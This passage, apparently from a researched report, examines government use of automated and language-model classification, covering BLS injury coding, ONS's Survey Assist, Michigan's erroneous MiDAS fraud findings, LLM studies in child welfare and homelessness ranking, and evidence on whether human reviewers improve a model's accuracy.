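The model's share fell for all five injury codes and rose for occupation, which belongs to a separate scheme. On average, the share of codes left to people rose from 8 to about 19 per cent. BLS avoided a full return to manual coding, but it needed enough trained coders to do more than twice their usual share of the work. These percentages measure how much the model coded, not how accurate it was under the new scheme.

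### Survey Assist

The UK's ONS intends to let software alone classify individual cases in the Transformed Labour Force Survey, an online survey about people's work. ONS's *Survey Assist*, a transparency record published in October 2025, describes the tool of the same name that ONS is developing for this, which builds on ClassifAI. If a respondent says they work in a "primary school", the tool can assign an industry code directly. "School" alone is too vague, so a language model writes a follow-up question while the person is still filling in the survey, and the tool uses the answer to choose a code. ONS also plans to add occupation codes.

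ONS says the tool's decisions will stand. Clerks check its codes during testing, but ONS considers the volume too large for them to do so in normal operation. Respondents will not see their codes and cannot correct or appeal them. ONS argues that respondents do not need an appeal because the codes do not directly affect them and are used only to produce statistics about the population. Analysts remain responsible for checking that those statistics are plausible.

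Survey Assist would replace a simpler program rather than a clerk, so letting it assign codes is less of a change than it may appear. The online survey already assigns codes automatically by matching answers against an index, and it asks no follow-up questions. Survey Assist would also get missing facts from the respondent, the only person who has them. ONS cannot go back to respondents once they have submitted the survey, so a clerk who reviewed the codes afterwards would often have to guess.

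The argument from aggregate use is weaker when errors are systematic. If the tool regularly assigned workers in one industry to another, the totals for both would be wrong, and no respondent could notice. ONS plans to guard against this by running the tool regularly, and whenever the underlying model changes, on a fixed set of answers that clerks have coded. Before publishing, it will also investigate industries that seem over- or under-represented. These checks are sensible, but a fixed set cannot contain kinds of work that appear later. ONS will also need a reference set coded under SIC 2026, the new industry classification it is preparing for.

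The record gives no accuracy figures and lists the tool as "pre-deployment". ONS planned to test it on thousands of volunteers before building it into the survey, which ONS hopes will become its main source of labour market statistics in 2027. Survey Assist therefore shows how an agency can justify issuing codes without reviewing each one, but it does not yet show whether this works.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

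Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system determine that people had committed fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) was not a language model. It followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of if-then rules. But it issued a category with serious consequences, and in many cases no official had to decide anything. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, which heard a lawsuit over the system, describes a process with these steps:

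1. The system searched claimants' records for discrepancies and flagged them.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire.
3. It used a logic tree to determine whether the claimant had committed fraud.
4. It started collecting the money, including by taking tax refunds and part of people's wages.

Under these rules, claimants were automatically deemed guilty of fraud if they did not return the questionnaire or if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, according to the federal appeals court decision *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2023). The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* alleged that people had ten days to respond and that the notice did not explain why the agency suspected them.

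Many of the suspicions came from faulty arithmetic. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the agency spread them evenly across the weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight. Averaging would make it look as if they had earned $500 every week, including the weeks of unemployment. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

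The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The computer alone had resolved 40,195 of these cases, and the agency reversed 85 per cent of them. The other 22,589 had started with the computer and then gone to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44 per cent of those.

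Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a higher and more widely known error rate of 93 per cent, but that figure came from an earlier review of only some of the cases. Julia Dale, the agency's director, still used it in a letter defending her own reforms (Dale 2023). The 85 per cent figure is the better estimate because it covers far more of the findings.

Neither number shows that all the claimants were entitled to their benefits, though a fraud finding without evidence of fraud is still a wrong classification. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received money they were not owed but had not intended to commit fraud. Others may have won a reversal for lack of evidence. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on cases with some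 staff involvement, attributes 72 per cent of reversals to averaged wages. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer could supply wages for each week, and employers often did not.

The gap between 85 and 44 per cent suggests that investigators helped, although their cases may have been different to begin with. It is more striking that so many findings were wrong despite their involvement. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) offers a likely explanation. Even where MiDAS had not decided the plaintiffs' cases entirely by itself, the agency had applied the same logic trees, which required a finding of fraud if someone failed to answer the questionnaire. Officials who had to follow that rule would reach the same wrong findings as the computer.

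State law set penalties of 400 per cent, according to the Associated Press (2017). The agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). He appealed in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned the money. Teddy Broe missed his notices because the agency had sent them to an online account he no longer used. The agency took his tax refunds too, before reversing its decision.

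Penalties and interest went into a state fund, which grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, Michigan Public reported. A false finding could therefore bring in money until someone challenged it. BLS had no comparable reason to tolerate a wrong injury code.

### What separates these systems

The more a classification affects a person, the less error an agency can accept. At BLS, a model that got the event wrong in 30 per cent of cases improved on a manual process that got it wrong in 48 per cent, and no injured worker lost money either way. A fraud system would need to meet a far higher standard. Even if MiDAS had been right in 95 per cent of the cases it resolved alone, it would still have falsely accused people in about 2,000 cases. Making fewer errors than staff is therefore a reasonable test for statistical coding but not a sufficient one for fraud accusations,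 where the existing process may itself be unacceptable.

An agency also needs to know the error rate before it relies on the system. BLS compared its models' codes with those of trained coders before letting the models assign any, and later built a stronger benchmark from expert decisions. In Michigan, the system had issued tens of thousands of findings before a review established the scale of the problem. The error rate was near 85 per cent, so reinvestigating even 100 randomly chosen findings in the first months would almost certainly have exposed it. Investigators would have had to contact claimants and employers, because wage records don't show whether someone intended to deceive the agency.

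The systems also handled missing or unfamiliar information differently. BLS sent uncertain cases, and later Covid cases, to people, and ONS wants its tool to ask another question. MiDAS treated a failure to answer as proof of fraud, though people may not answer because they have moved, have stopped checking an account, or do not understand the question. Making the model more accurate on complete records would not fix that rule. The agency that used MiDAS stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015. Trained staff then had to investigate each case and contact the claimant or employer if they needed more information.

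Finally, someone has to be able to correct mistakes before they do lasting harm. Statistical offices can do this without hearing from the people concerned, by checking a sample and recoding the data before publication. A wrongly accused claimant needs to receive a notice and an explanation, and to have an appeal heard in time. Michigan's appeals process was overwhelmed. The backlog of unemployment appeals was already growing before MiDAS launched and peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016).

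Some of the fixes were simple. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) reports that the agency agreed to send fraud determinations by post as well as email, to obtain wage records it could match to particular weeks, and to keep delaying collection while an appeal was pending. It also began refunding more than $20.8 million after its review.

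Compensation took much longer. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state because they had no other adequate remedy for the violations they alleged. State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement that October, but an earlier ruling had limited the case to people who first had money taken on or after 9 March 2015. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that a court approved the settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024. That was more than eight years after the agency switched off automated fraud findings.

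## Why keep an official as the final classifier?

Some reasons for keeping an official as the final classifier assume that officials choose the right category more often than a model does. These reasons weaken as models improve, and for coding workplace injuries they were already much weaker by 2017. Other reasons concern who is entitled to decide a case, explain the decision and answer for it, and these would apply even if the model never made a mistake. An agency should know which kind of reason it is relying on, because better test results weaken only the first kind.

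### Where an official may be more accurate

An official can look for facts that are not in the file. A customs officer can open the box, and a benefits officer can phone the claimant's employer. Many files lack the fact that decides the case, as Canada's import records did. But an official who only reads the file given to the model does not have this advantage. Software can also prompt people for missing facts, as ONS intends Survey Assist to do. The official's advantage is clearest where someone has to visit a home, inspect goods or win a person's trust.

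A professional who reads the model's output may also catch a mistake in it. *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of AI in the UK public sector, includes a second-hand account of a social worker who used Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different", and the interviewee thought the client might have received the wrong care plan if the social worker had not read it. Such checks would be less necessary if the summaries were more reliable.

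Officials may also recognise a new kind of case. BLS had people code its Covid cases, while the model continued to code most of the others. An agency therefore needs people to watch for changes in the incoming cases, but they do not have to decide every case.

Finally, some standards are hard to write down. Guidance can give examples of when a claimant is fit for work or a child is safe at home, but it cannot cover every combination of circumstances. Officials are supposed to use their training and experience to decide the remaining cases. Two groups of researchers have tested language models on this kind of work, in child welfare and in homelessness services.

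### Case notes in Canadian child welfare

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency that was worried about staying involved with some families for too long. The agency draws up a service plan for most families, with activities such as a parent learning to control his anger. Caseworkers write notes about every visit, call and email. The researchers tested whether a language model could identify the notes that showed work on an activity in the plan.

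The researchers used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model they could run locally without sending confidential notes elsewhere. Their data covered 720 families whose cases had closed by June 2025. For the test, they took 100 of these cases, 25 from each of four ranges of length. The first author labelled about 6,000 notes by hand and consulted two colleagues from the agency about the ambiguous ones.

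The table compares the model's labels with the human ones. Cohen's kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

| Length of case | Same label | Kappa | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
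|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.604 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.550 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.402 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.470 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model did worse on longer cases, mostly because it reported work on the plan where the human reader found none. A manager who relied on its labels would overestimate how closely caseworkers followed the plan, especially in the difficult cases that the agency most wanted to understand.

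Developers could fix the causes of many of these errors. The researchers had removed names from the notes, so the model often could not tell whether the right person had carried out an activity. It missed some relevant notes because it did not recognise a hospital's acronym or the name of a mental health form. It also interpreted phrases such as "safety plan" in their everyday sense instead of their specific child welfare sense. A larger model with a glossary would probably avoid some of these mistakes.

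Other cases had no agreed answer. One plan called for the agency to get two separated parents to work with a family mediator. The parents were in conflict, so the caseworker reluctantly arranged the children's visits between them, which was not part of her main duties. Managers might not count this as work on the plan, but caseworkers might, because they often step outside their formal role to build trust with a family. A better model cannot settle this disagreement, because someone at the agency has to decide what counts as work on the plan.

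Moon and colleagues still found the model useful for following how a case develops. They had it sort the notes by theme and combined the results with the human labels. Caseworkers generally kept to the plan in short cases, but in the longest ones the notes moved away from it as new problems came up. For example, a plan might call for better contact between a parent and child, but the parent is then put under house arrest and cannot visit. A tool that showed this drift could prompt a caseworker to revise the plan. The researchers concluded that language models can help caseworkers find such patterns but should not replace their judgement.

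### Ranking homeless households in St Louis

Many North American communities use a questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, to help decide who should get scarce housing first. It turns a household's answers about health, safety and housing history into a score, which caseworkers consider alongside their own judgement. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could rank households from the same answers, using St Louis records from 2021 to 2024.

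Language models are unreliable at ranking all the households at once, so each model compared two at a time and chose which should have priority for more intensive help. The researchers did this for a random sample of about 40 per cent of all possible pairs and combined the results into a full ranking. They ran this twice with each model. The table shows how closely the two rankings matched, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

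| Group | Households | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A household near the top of the first list could easily be near the bottom of the second, although nothing about it had changed. The answers that most influenced the ranking also changed from run to run, and some of the most influential were blanks. Some of the instability may come from the random choice of pairs, but knowing that would not help an applicant.

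Both models were small, because the researchers could not send confidential records to outside companies. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two models with 70 billion parameters, only on a simpler task with ten pairs of published household profiles. Each model answered ten times per pair and mostly gave the same answer. The low scores in the table may therefore not be typical of larger models.

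The models also disagreed about values in the simpler task. When they saw only the predicted risk that each household would become homeless again, seven of the eight favoured the household with the lower risk, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the one with the higher risk. Homelessness services in the United States are supposed to put vulnerable households first, but the prompt did not mention this. A model can follow such a policy only if someone tells it to, and whether to help those in greatest need or those likely to benefit most is a political choice.

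It is hard to say whether the officials' own decisions were better. Pokharel and colleagues checked how well each ranking predicted who received intensive help, using a measure that is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect prediction. For single adults, the official questionnaire scored about 0.69, Llama 0.62 and DeepSeek slightly above 0.5. For families and young people, neither the models nor the official scores did much better than guesswork. Whether a household gets housing also depends on what is free that week, so these figures are weak evidence of who should have received it.

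The same team published a follow-up in June 2026. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, used the St Louis records again and added emergency patients whom nurses had sorted by urgency. They tested newer small models from DeepSeek and Qwen alongside the same Llama model, and measured two kinds of inconsistency. A model can give different rankings on different runs, or it can contradict itself within a run by putting household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. For large groups, the score for the second problem is roughly:

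consistency = 1 − 4 × share of threes that form such a circle

A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a circle in a quarter of all threes and score about 0.

In all four datasets, Llama contradicted itself least and Qwen's rankings varied least between runs. An agency that tested only one kind of consistency would therefore choose a different model depending on which kind it tested. Neither score measures whether the rankings are right, and Pokharel and colleagues point out that their measures cannot detect a model that is consistently biased. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results do not establish how today's leading models would rank the same households.

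### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Legislatures usually give the power to decide to an agency or an office-holder. Officials answer to superiors, who answer to elected politicians. If an official lets a model decide instead, perhaps nobody in this chain has made the judgement the law requires. A legislature could change the law, so this is a reason to wait for its permission rather than a permanent objection to automation.

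The concern is more serious when a category depends on a choice between values. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a law paper, warns of "values laundering", in which a system settles such a choice while appearing neutral. The choice in St Louis between the neediest households and those likely to benefit most is an example. But a council could make that choice once, in public, and have a model apply it. The argument therefore supports having people set the policy more than it supports having an official decide every case.

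Officials also have to give reasons. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a government decision to be legitimate, because a legitimate state governs through rules and reasons. A language model can write out reasons, perhaps better than a busy official would, but a fluent explanation may not describe what led the model to the category. People also make up reasons after the fact, so an official improves on the model only by actually considering the case and being prepared to defend the result.

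Someone must also answer for errors, and an agency can discipline an official but not a model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes "tracing" as one condition for holding a person responsible. The system's behaviour must be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. That person may be the manager who chose the model and set its threshold, rather than the official who approved the classification. An agency can therefore meet this condition without having an official decide each case, provided it names the manager in advance and gives them the power to stop the system.

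The last reason is that people should be able to argue with whoever decides about them. A claimant who missed an appointment may want to give her reasons to someone who can change their mind. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites three positions. Citron argues that automated decisions threaten due process, because people often receive no notice and cannot properly challenge the result. Binns holds that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethical and contextual questions. Huq, however, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision.

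Green objects that relying on appeals to a person leaves the work to people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. After finding fraud, Michigan took tax refunds from people who had never seen the notices. A human decision before anything takes effect is therefore most needed for refusals and penalties.

Many practitioners want an official to keep the decision. One participant in *Fault Lines* said that AI should not be used for decisions that affect benefit payments or claims. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that policymakers in Los Angeles were open to tools for matching homeless people to housing, but they had in mind tools that would assist human decision-makers. Such views affect whether the public will accept a system, but they are not evidence that it would make bad decisions.

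These reasons may matter less in future. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that if AI systems shared the public's aims, their decisions would need less oversight. Courts and legislators, who now mostly check an agency's procedure, could use AI to check the substance of its decisions with little effort. But someone would first have to establish that a system shared those aims, and it would be unwise to rely on assurances from the system or the company selling it.

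### Objections to a human final classifier

The most obvious objection is that officials are inconsistent and biased too. Green reports that judges in several parts of the United States often rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Officials have discretion so they can respond to unusual circumstances, which means some variation is intended, but racial bias is not.

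One reply is that an error in a single system can affect everyone it covers, whereas a claimant whom one official treats unfairly may do better with another. This reply is weaker if many officials share the same prejudice, and an agency may find it easier to measure and correct bias in one model than in hundreds of people. The objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that officials are more accurate or fairer, but it does not show that a model can be held accountable for a decision.

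Another objection is that the official's review may be nominal. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece, argues that a reviewer may lack the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge a system. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that even a careful reviewer comes too late, because the system's designers have already made the important choices about goals and data. In St Louis, an official who checked individual rankings might never notice that the model was favouring lower-risk households throughout.

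Defenders of human review can reply that these faults come from how agencies organise it, and that an agency can give officials more time and the authority to disagree. This is fair, but the case for a human final classifier then depends on resources that the agency may have bought the model to save. If an official must confirm 300 proposals in a seven-hour day, each one gets 84 seconds, which is enough time to read a short description but not to ring an employer.

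That official may still take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame someone who had little control over what the system did. The nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. The Observer's examples are the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France aircraft and the safety driver of an Uber car.

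Green describes a similar case in policing. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but their department had chosen to give them a system that the chief himself had said was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

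Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that AI need not blur responsibility in this way. They set three conditions for using it: lines of human accountability must be clear and just, staff must be able to verify that the system works correctly, and the agency should not use AI where doing so would undermine its legitimacy or stewardship. To meet the second condition, the agency would also have to give staff the results of regular audits, because an official who sees one proposal at a time cannot tell whether the model is wrong in 2 per cent of cases or 20.

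Finally, delay harms applicants. Suppose that having an official check every claim adds four weeks and corrects 20 errors in 1,000 claims. The other 980 people wait four more weeks for the answer they would have received anyway. This may be worthwhile if the errors are false accusations of fraud, but probably not if they are small underpayments that the agency can correct later. Slow casework can also do harm in child welfare. The agency that worked with Moon and colleagues noted that prolonged involvement is intrusive and stressful for families and keeps caseworkers from helping others.

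An agency could reduce the delay by letting the model issue approvals and sending possible refusals to an official. Most claimants with a good case would then get a quick answer, and an official would still consider every case before a benefit was refused. The agency would still have to check some approvals, because people who receive money by mistake may later have to repay it.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

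Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than having no such rules. He examined 41 policies, including laws, proposed laws and guidance documents. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some call for "meaningful" oversight.

His first point is that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. The research he reviews suggests that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that explanations of its output often do not help. He also sees a basic difficulty in asking staff to check an algorithm's work when the agency usually adopted it because it expected it to outperform them at that task.

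The second criticism is that an ineffective safeguard makes a bad tool look acceptable. If a law allows an algorithm so long as an official has the last word, an agency can answer doubts about the algorithm's accuracy by pointing to the official. The Austrian employment service, for example, called its job-seeker assessment algorithm objective and precise, but when people raised concerns, it described the algorithm as merely a "second opinion".

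Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a risk score called COMPAS could inform a judge's sentence but not determine it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and a score that may change one still has influence even when the judge has discretion. An agency faces a similar choice when it has officials confirm categories proposed by a model. Officials will save little time if they first work out every category themselves, and if they don't, they are relying on the model to some extent.

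He does not conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide everything. How much agencies should delegate to them depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task, as the table shows.

| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides all or most cases | Officials decide all or most cases, and use the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |
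| Untrustworthy algorithm | Officials decide all or most cases, and use the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | Officials decide alone |

Injury coding at BLS fits the top left of this table. Ten-digit tariff coding belongs at the bottom left on the published scores. Its rules leave little discretion, but the best system on HSCodeComp was right less than half the time. Tariff coding could move up as models improve. A decision about whether a child is safe at home would stay on the right however accurate the models became, because it requires discretion.

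Green proposes two stages before an agency uses an algorithm for a high-stakes decision. First, the agency must publish a written justification showing that the algorithm suits the decision and does not cross a "red line", such as violating fundamental rights. If officials are to oversee the algorithm, the agency must also have evidence that they can. For this, Green suggests experiments with lay people, then with the practitioners who would use the tool, and a plan for monitoring those practitioners afterwards. In the second stage, the public reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm until it has been approved.

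The proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency's leaders, who choose the tool, rather than on the official who has to work with it. But the process would be slow, and in the meantime applicants would have to put up with the agency's existing way of making decisions, however bad it was. An agency should therefore have to publish the error rate of its current decisions alongside the algorithm's.

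Parts of the argument also need updating for language models. Green wrote mainly about risk scores and other predictive tools, and assumed that algorithms follow predetermined rules and cannot adapt to unusual circumstances. A language model can take account of an unusual circumstance described in the file, although the St Louis results show that it may not do so the same way each time. Green's standard for trustworthiness includes access to an algorithm's source code and training data. Most commercial language models would not meet that standard however accurate they were, so an agency that wanted to use one would have to argue that thorough testing on its own cases was an adequate substitute.

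## Do officials catch the model's mistakes when they see its proposal?

An official who reviews a proposal can correct a wrong category, but can also replace a right one with a wrong one. Whether review makes the results more accurate depends on how often each happens:

final error rate = m(1 − d) + (1 − m)w

Here m is the share of cases in which the model's proposal is wrong, d is the share of those errors that the official corrects, and w is the share of correct proposals that the official wrongly changes. The first part of the formula covers model errors that the official leaves uncorrected, and the second covers errors that the official adds. The table applies the formula to 1,000 cases, using invented rates.

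| Model's error rate (m) | Errors corrected (d) | Correct proposals spoiled (w) | Model errors left | New errors | Final error rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 40% | 3% | 60 | 27 | 8.7% |
| 10% | 20% | 3% | 80 | 27 | 10.7% |
| 2% | 40% | 3% | 12 | 29 | 4.1% |
| 2% | 100% | 3% | 0 | 29 | 2.9% |

If a model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, an official who wrongly changes 3 per cent of its correct proposals must correct enough of its errors to make up for the damage. Correcting 40 per cent of the errors raises accuracy slightly, but correcting only 20 per cent lowers it below the model's own. If the model is wrong in just 2 per cent of cases, the same official lowers accuracy even by correcting every error, because the correct proposals the official spoils outnumber the model's errors.

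Review reduces errors only if d exceeds w(1 − m) ÷ m. The next table shows this threshold for two values of w.

| Model's error rate | Minimum d if w is 1% | Minimum d if w is 3% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 2% | 7% |
| 10% | 9% | 27% |
| 5% | 19% | 57% |
| 3% | 32% | 97% |
| 2% | 49% | impossible |

An agency that replaces its model with a better one should therefore measure the effect of review again. Suppose the new model is wrong in 3 per cent of cases instead of 10, and officials still correct 40 per cent of its errors and wrongly change 3 per cent of its correct proposals. The final error rate falls from 8.7 to 4.7 per cent, but the model alone would have been wrong in only 3 per cent of cases.

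The formula gives all errors equal weight, but some are often more harmful than others. Suppose officials review 1,000 proposed refusals of a benefit, of which 20 are wrong. At the rates in the third row of the first table, they correctly approve 8 people who are entitled to the benefit and wrongly approve 29 who are not. An agency could reasonably accept this loss of accuracy for the sake of fairness if it thought a wrongful refusal at least four times as harmful as a wrongful payment.

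In a scheme with hundreds of categories, an official may also notice that a proposal is wrong and then choose another wrong category. Only cases that end up in the right category should count towards d.

Most agencies could easily count how often officials override the model, but this count is of little use by itself. In the first row of the table, officials override 67 proposals in 1,000, and 27 of those overrides are mistakes. Officials who corrected 67 of the 100 errors and overrode no correct proposals would have the same override rate. A very low rate is more informative, because officials cannot have corrected more proposals than they overrode. If they override 1 per cent of proposals and an independent check finds that 10 per cent were wrong, they have caught at most one error in ten.

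### What experiments have found

A low d is often a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A high w can come from the opposite tendency, distrusting a program that is usually right. Few studies report d and w directly, but many compare people who receive AI advice with people working alone, and some also measure the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an official does when reviewing the model's proposal.

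The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy and error, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = (average performance of the combination − average performance of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely results vary, and a small correction adjusts for sample size. A positive g means the combination did better. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

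The same team has since built a system in which AI agents search for new studies, extract their results and update the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results for experiments with generative AI, such as language models. The studies barely overlap with those in the earlier analysis, but the overall pattern is the same.

| Combination compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
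|---|---:|---:|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. An agency that only compares assisted officials with unassisted ones will probably find that the assistant helps, but it will not learn whether the officials are making the model's results better or worse. Most research has the same gap. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis come from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

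The 2024 analysis found a larger loss when the AI was better than the people. The combination then scored 0.54 below the AI alone, though still 0.74 above the people alone. When the people were better, the combination scored 0.46 above them. In tasks where people chose from fixed options, as in classification, the combination scored 0.27 below the better of the people and the AI. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, it scored 0.19 above, though that gain could have been due to chance.

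Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which the same arrangement helped with one task and harmed another. Participants saw a case and the AI's prediction, sometimes with a description of how accurate the AI was on cases of that type. The interface, participant pool and AI's accuracy were the same for each task.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
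| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The formula gives limits for d and w in these two tasks. With the hotel reviews, the final error rate was 4 points higher than the AI's, so participants introduced more errors than they corrected, and they wrongly changed at least 5 per cent of the AI's correct predictions. With the birds, the error rate fell by 17 points from the AI's 27 per cent, so participants corrected at least 63 per cent of its mistakes.

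Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, which would explain the results. An official who overrides the model whenever they would have chosen differently replaces the model's error rate with their own. At BLS, where the neural network was more accurate than the manual process, reviewers who always trusted their own judgement would have made the codes less accurate. To improve on a model that is better than they are, reviewers need to know when to override it.

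The newer evidence is less encouraging for cases where people outperform the AI. The 2026 analysis found that generative AI greatly improved people's performance when the AI was better than they were, but not when they were better. Showing skilled officials a mediocre model's proposals may therefore not help.

Results varied widely around these averages. In both analyses, more than 90 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The participants in the earlier analysis included doctors, students and people recruited online, whose incentives differ from those of an official with a caseload. Choosing the better performer after seeing the results also sets a slightly demanding standard, because the winner may have been lucky. The 2026 figures are also at risk of error because AI agents did nearly all the screening and data extraction.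 The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

The two analyses give good reason to doubt that adding an official to an accurate model will usually improve accuracy, but neither can provide values of d and w for a customs or benefits office.

### How reliance can grow

A short trial may overestimate how well officials will check proposals later. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion article about his own experiments, Spatola (2026) reports that people relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers instead of helping them think the problem through. When the system later gave wrong answers, they were less able to detect even obvious errors.

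The article gives no figures, so it cannot show how quickly or how far d falls. But even a modest decline could matter. If officials in the first example above went from correcting 40 per cent of the errors to correcting only 20 per cent, they would go from improving the results to making them worse. The agency's usual statistics might not reveal this. Officials would override fewer proposals and probably work faster, and a manager could take both as signs that the model had improved.

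Spatola attributes part of the problem to working conditions. An official who faces time pressure and productivity targets, and who has usually found the system helpful, can reasonably accept a proposal rather than spend time checking it. Telling that official to be more careful is unlikely to help much if the workload stays the same. Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after repeated use, and continuing to monitor how much they rely on the system once it is in operation.

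He also found that advice from human experts influenced people more than advice from algorithms. Officials might therefore find it harder to challenge a classification code chosen by a senior colleague than one proposed by a model. Agencies where staff already check each other's work cannot assume those checks are free of the same bias.

### The BLS experiment on suggested codes

Before it extended automated coding to most of its injury survey, BLS planned to test whether showing coders the software's suggestions would improve accuracy or save time. *Note to Reviewer* (Kaplan, 2021) describes the plan, and its file name dates it to April 2015. Kaplan had found no earlier research that directly tested how suggested codes affect human coders.

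The experiment would recruit 1,260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. BLS had too few coders for a large experiment, and it worried that a bad first experience might put them off suggested codes for good. The participants would classify 24 fictional workers, choosing from ten job titles for each. Kaplan chose familiar jobs, such as firefighter and waiter, so that the public could recognise them almost as quickly as trained coders recognise real cases.

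Most participants would see three suggested titles, while a control group of 60 would see none. The plan varied how and when the suggestions appeared and how difficult the cases were.

| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Description of the program | Still being tested and may make mistakes; or used many times and highly accurate |
| Information about each suggestion | A probability; a rank; or nothing |
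| Timing | Before the participant chooses; or afterwards, with a chance to change the answer |
| Job duties | Included; or left out |
| Labels on the suggestions | The title that looks right is marked as likely; or as unlikely |
| Alternatives suggested | Similar jobs; or clearly different ones |

Each participant would see one version of the program's description, the information and the timing, but both versions of everything else. For a nursing assistant, for example, the similar alternatives were personal care aide and physical therapist aide, and the clearly different ones were medical records technician and social worker. The researchers would record whether each answer was right, how long it took, how confident the participant felt and how difficult the case seemed.

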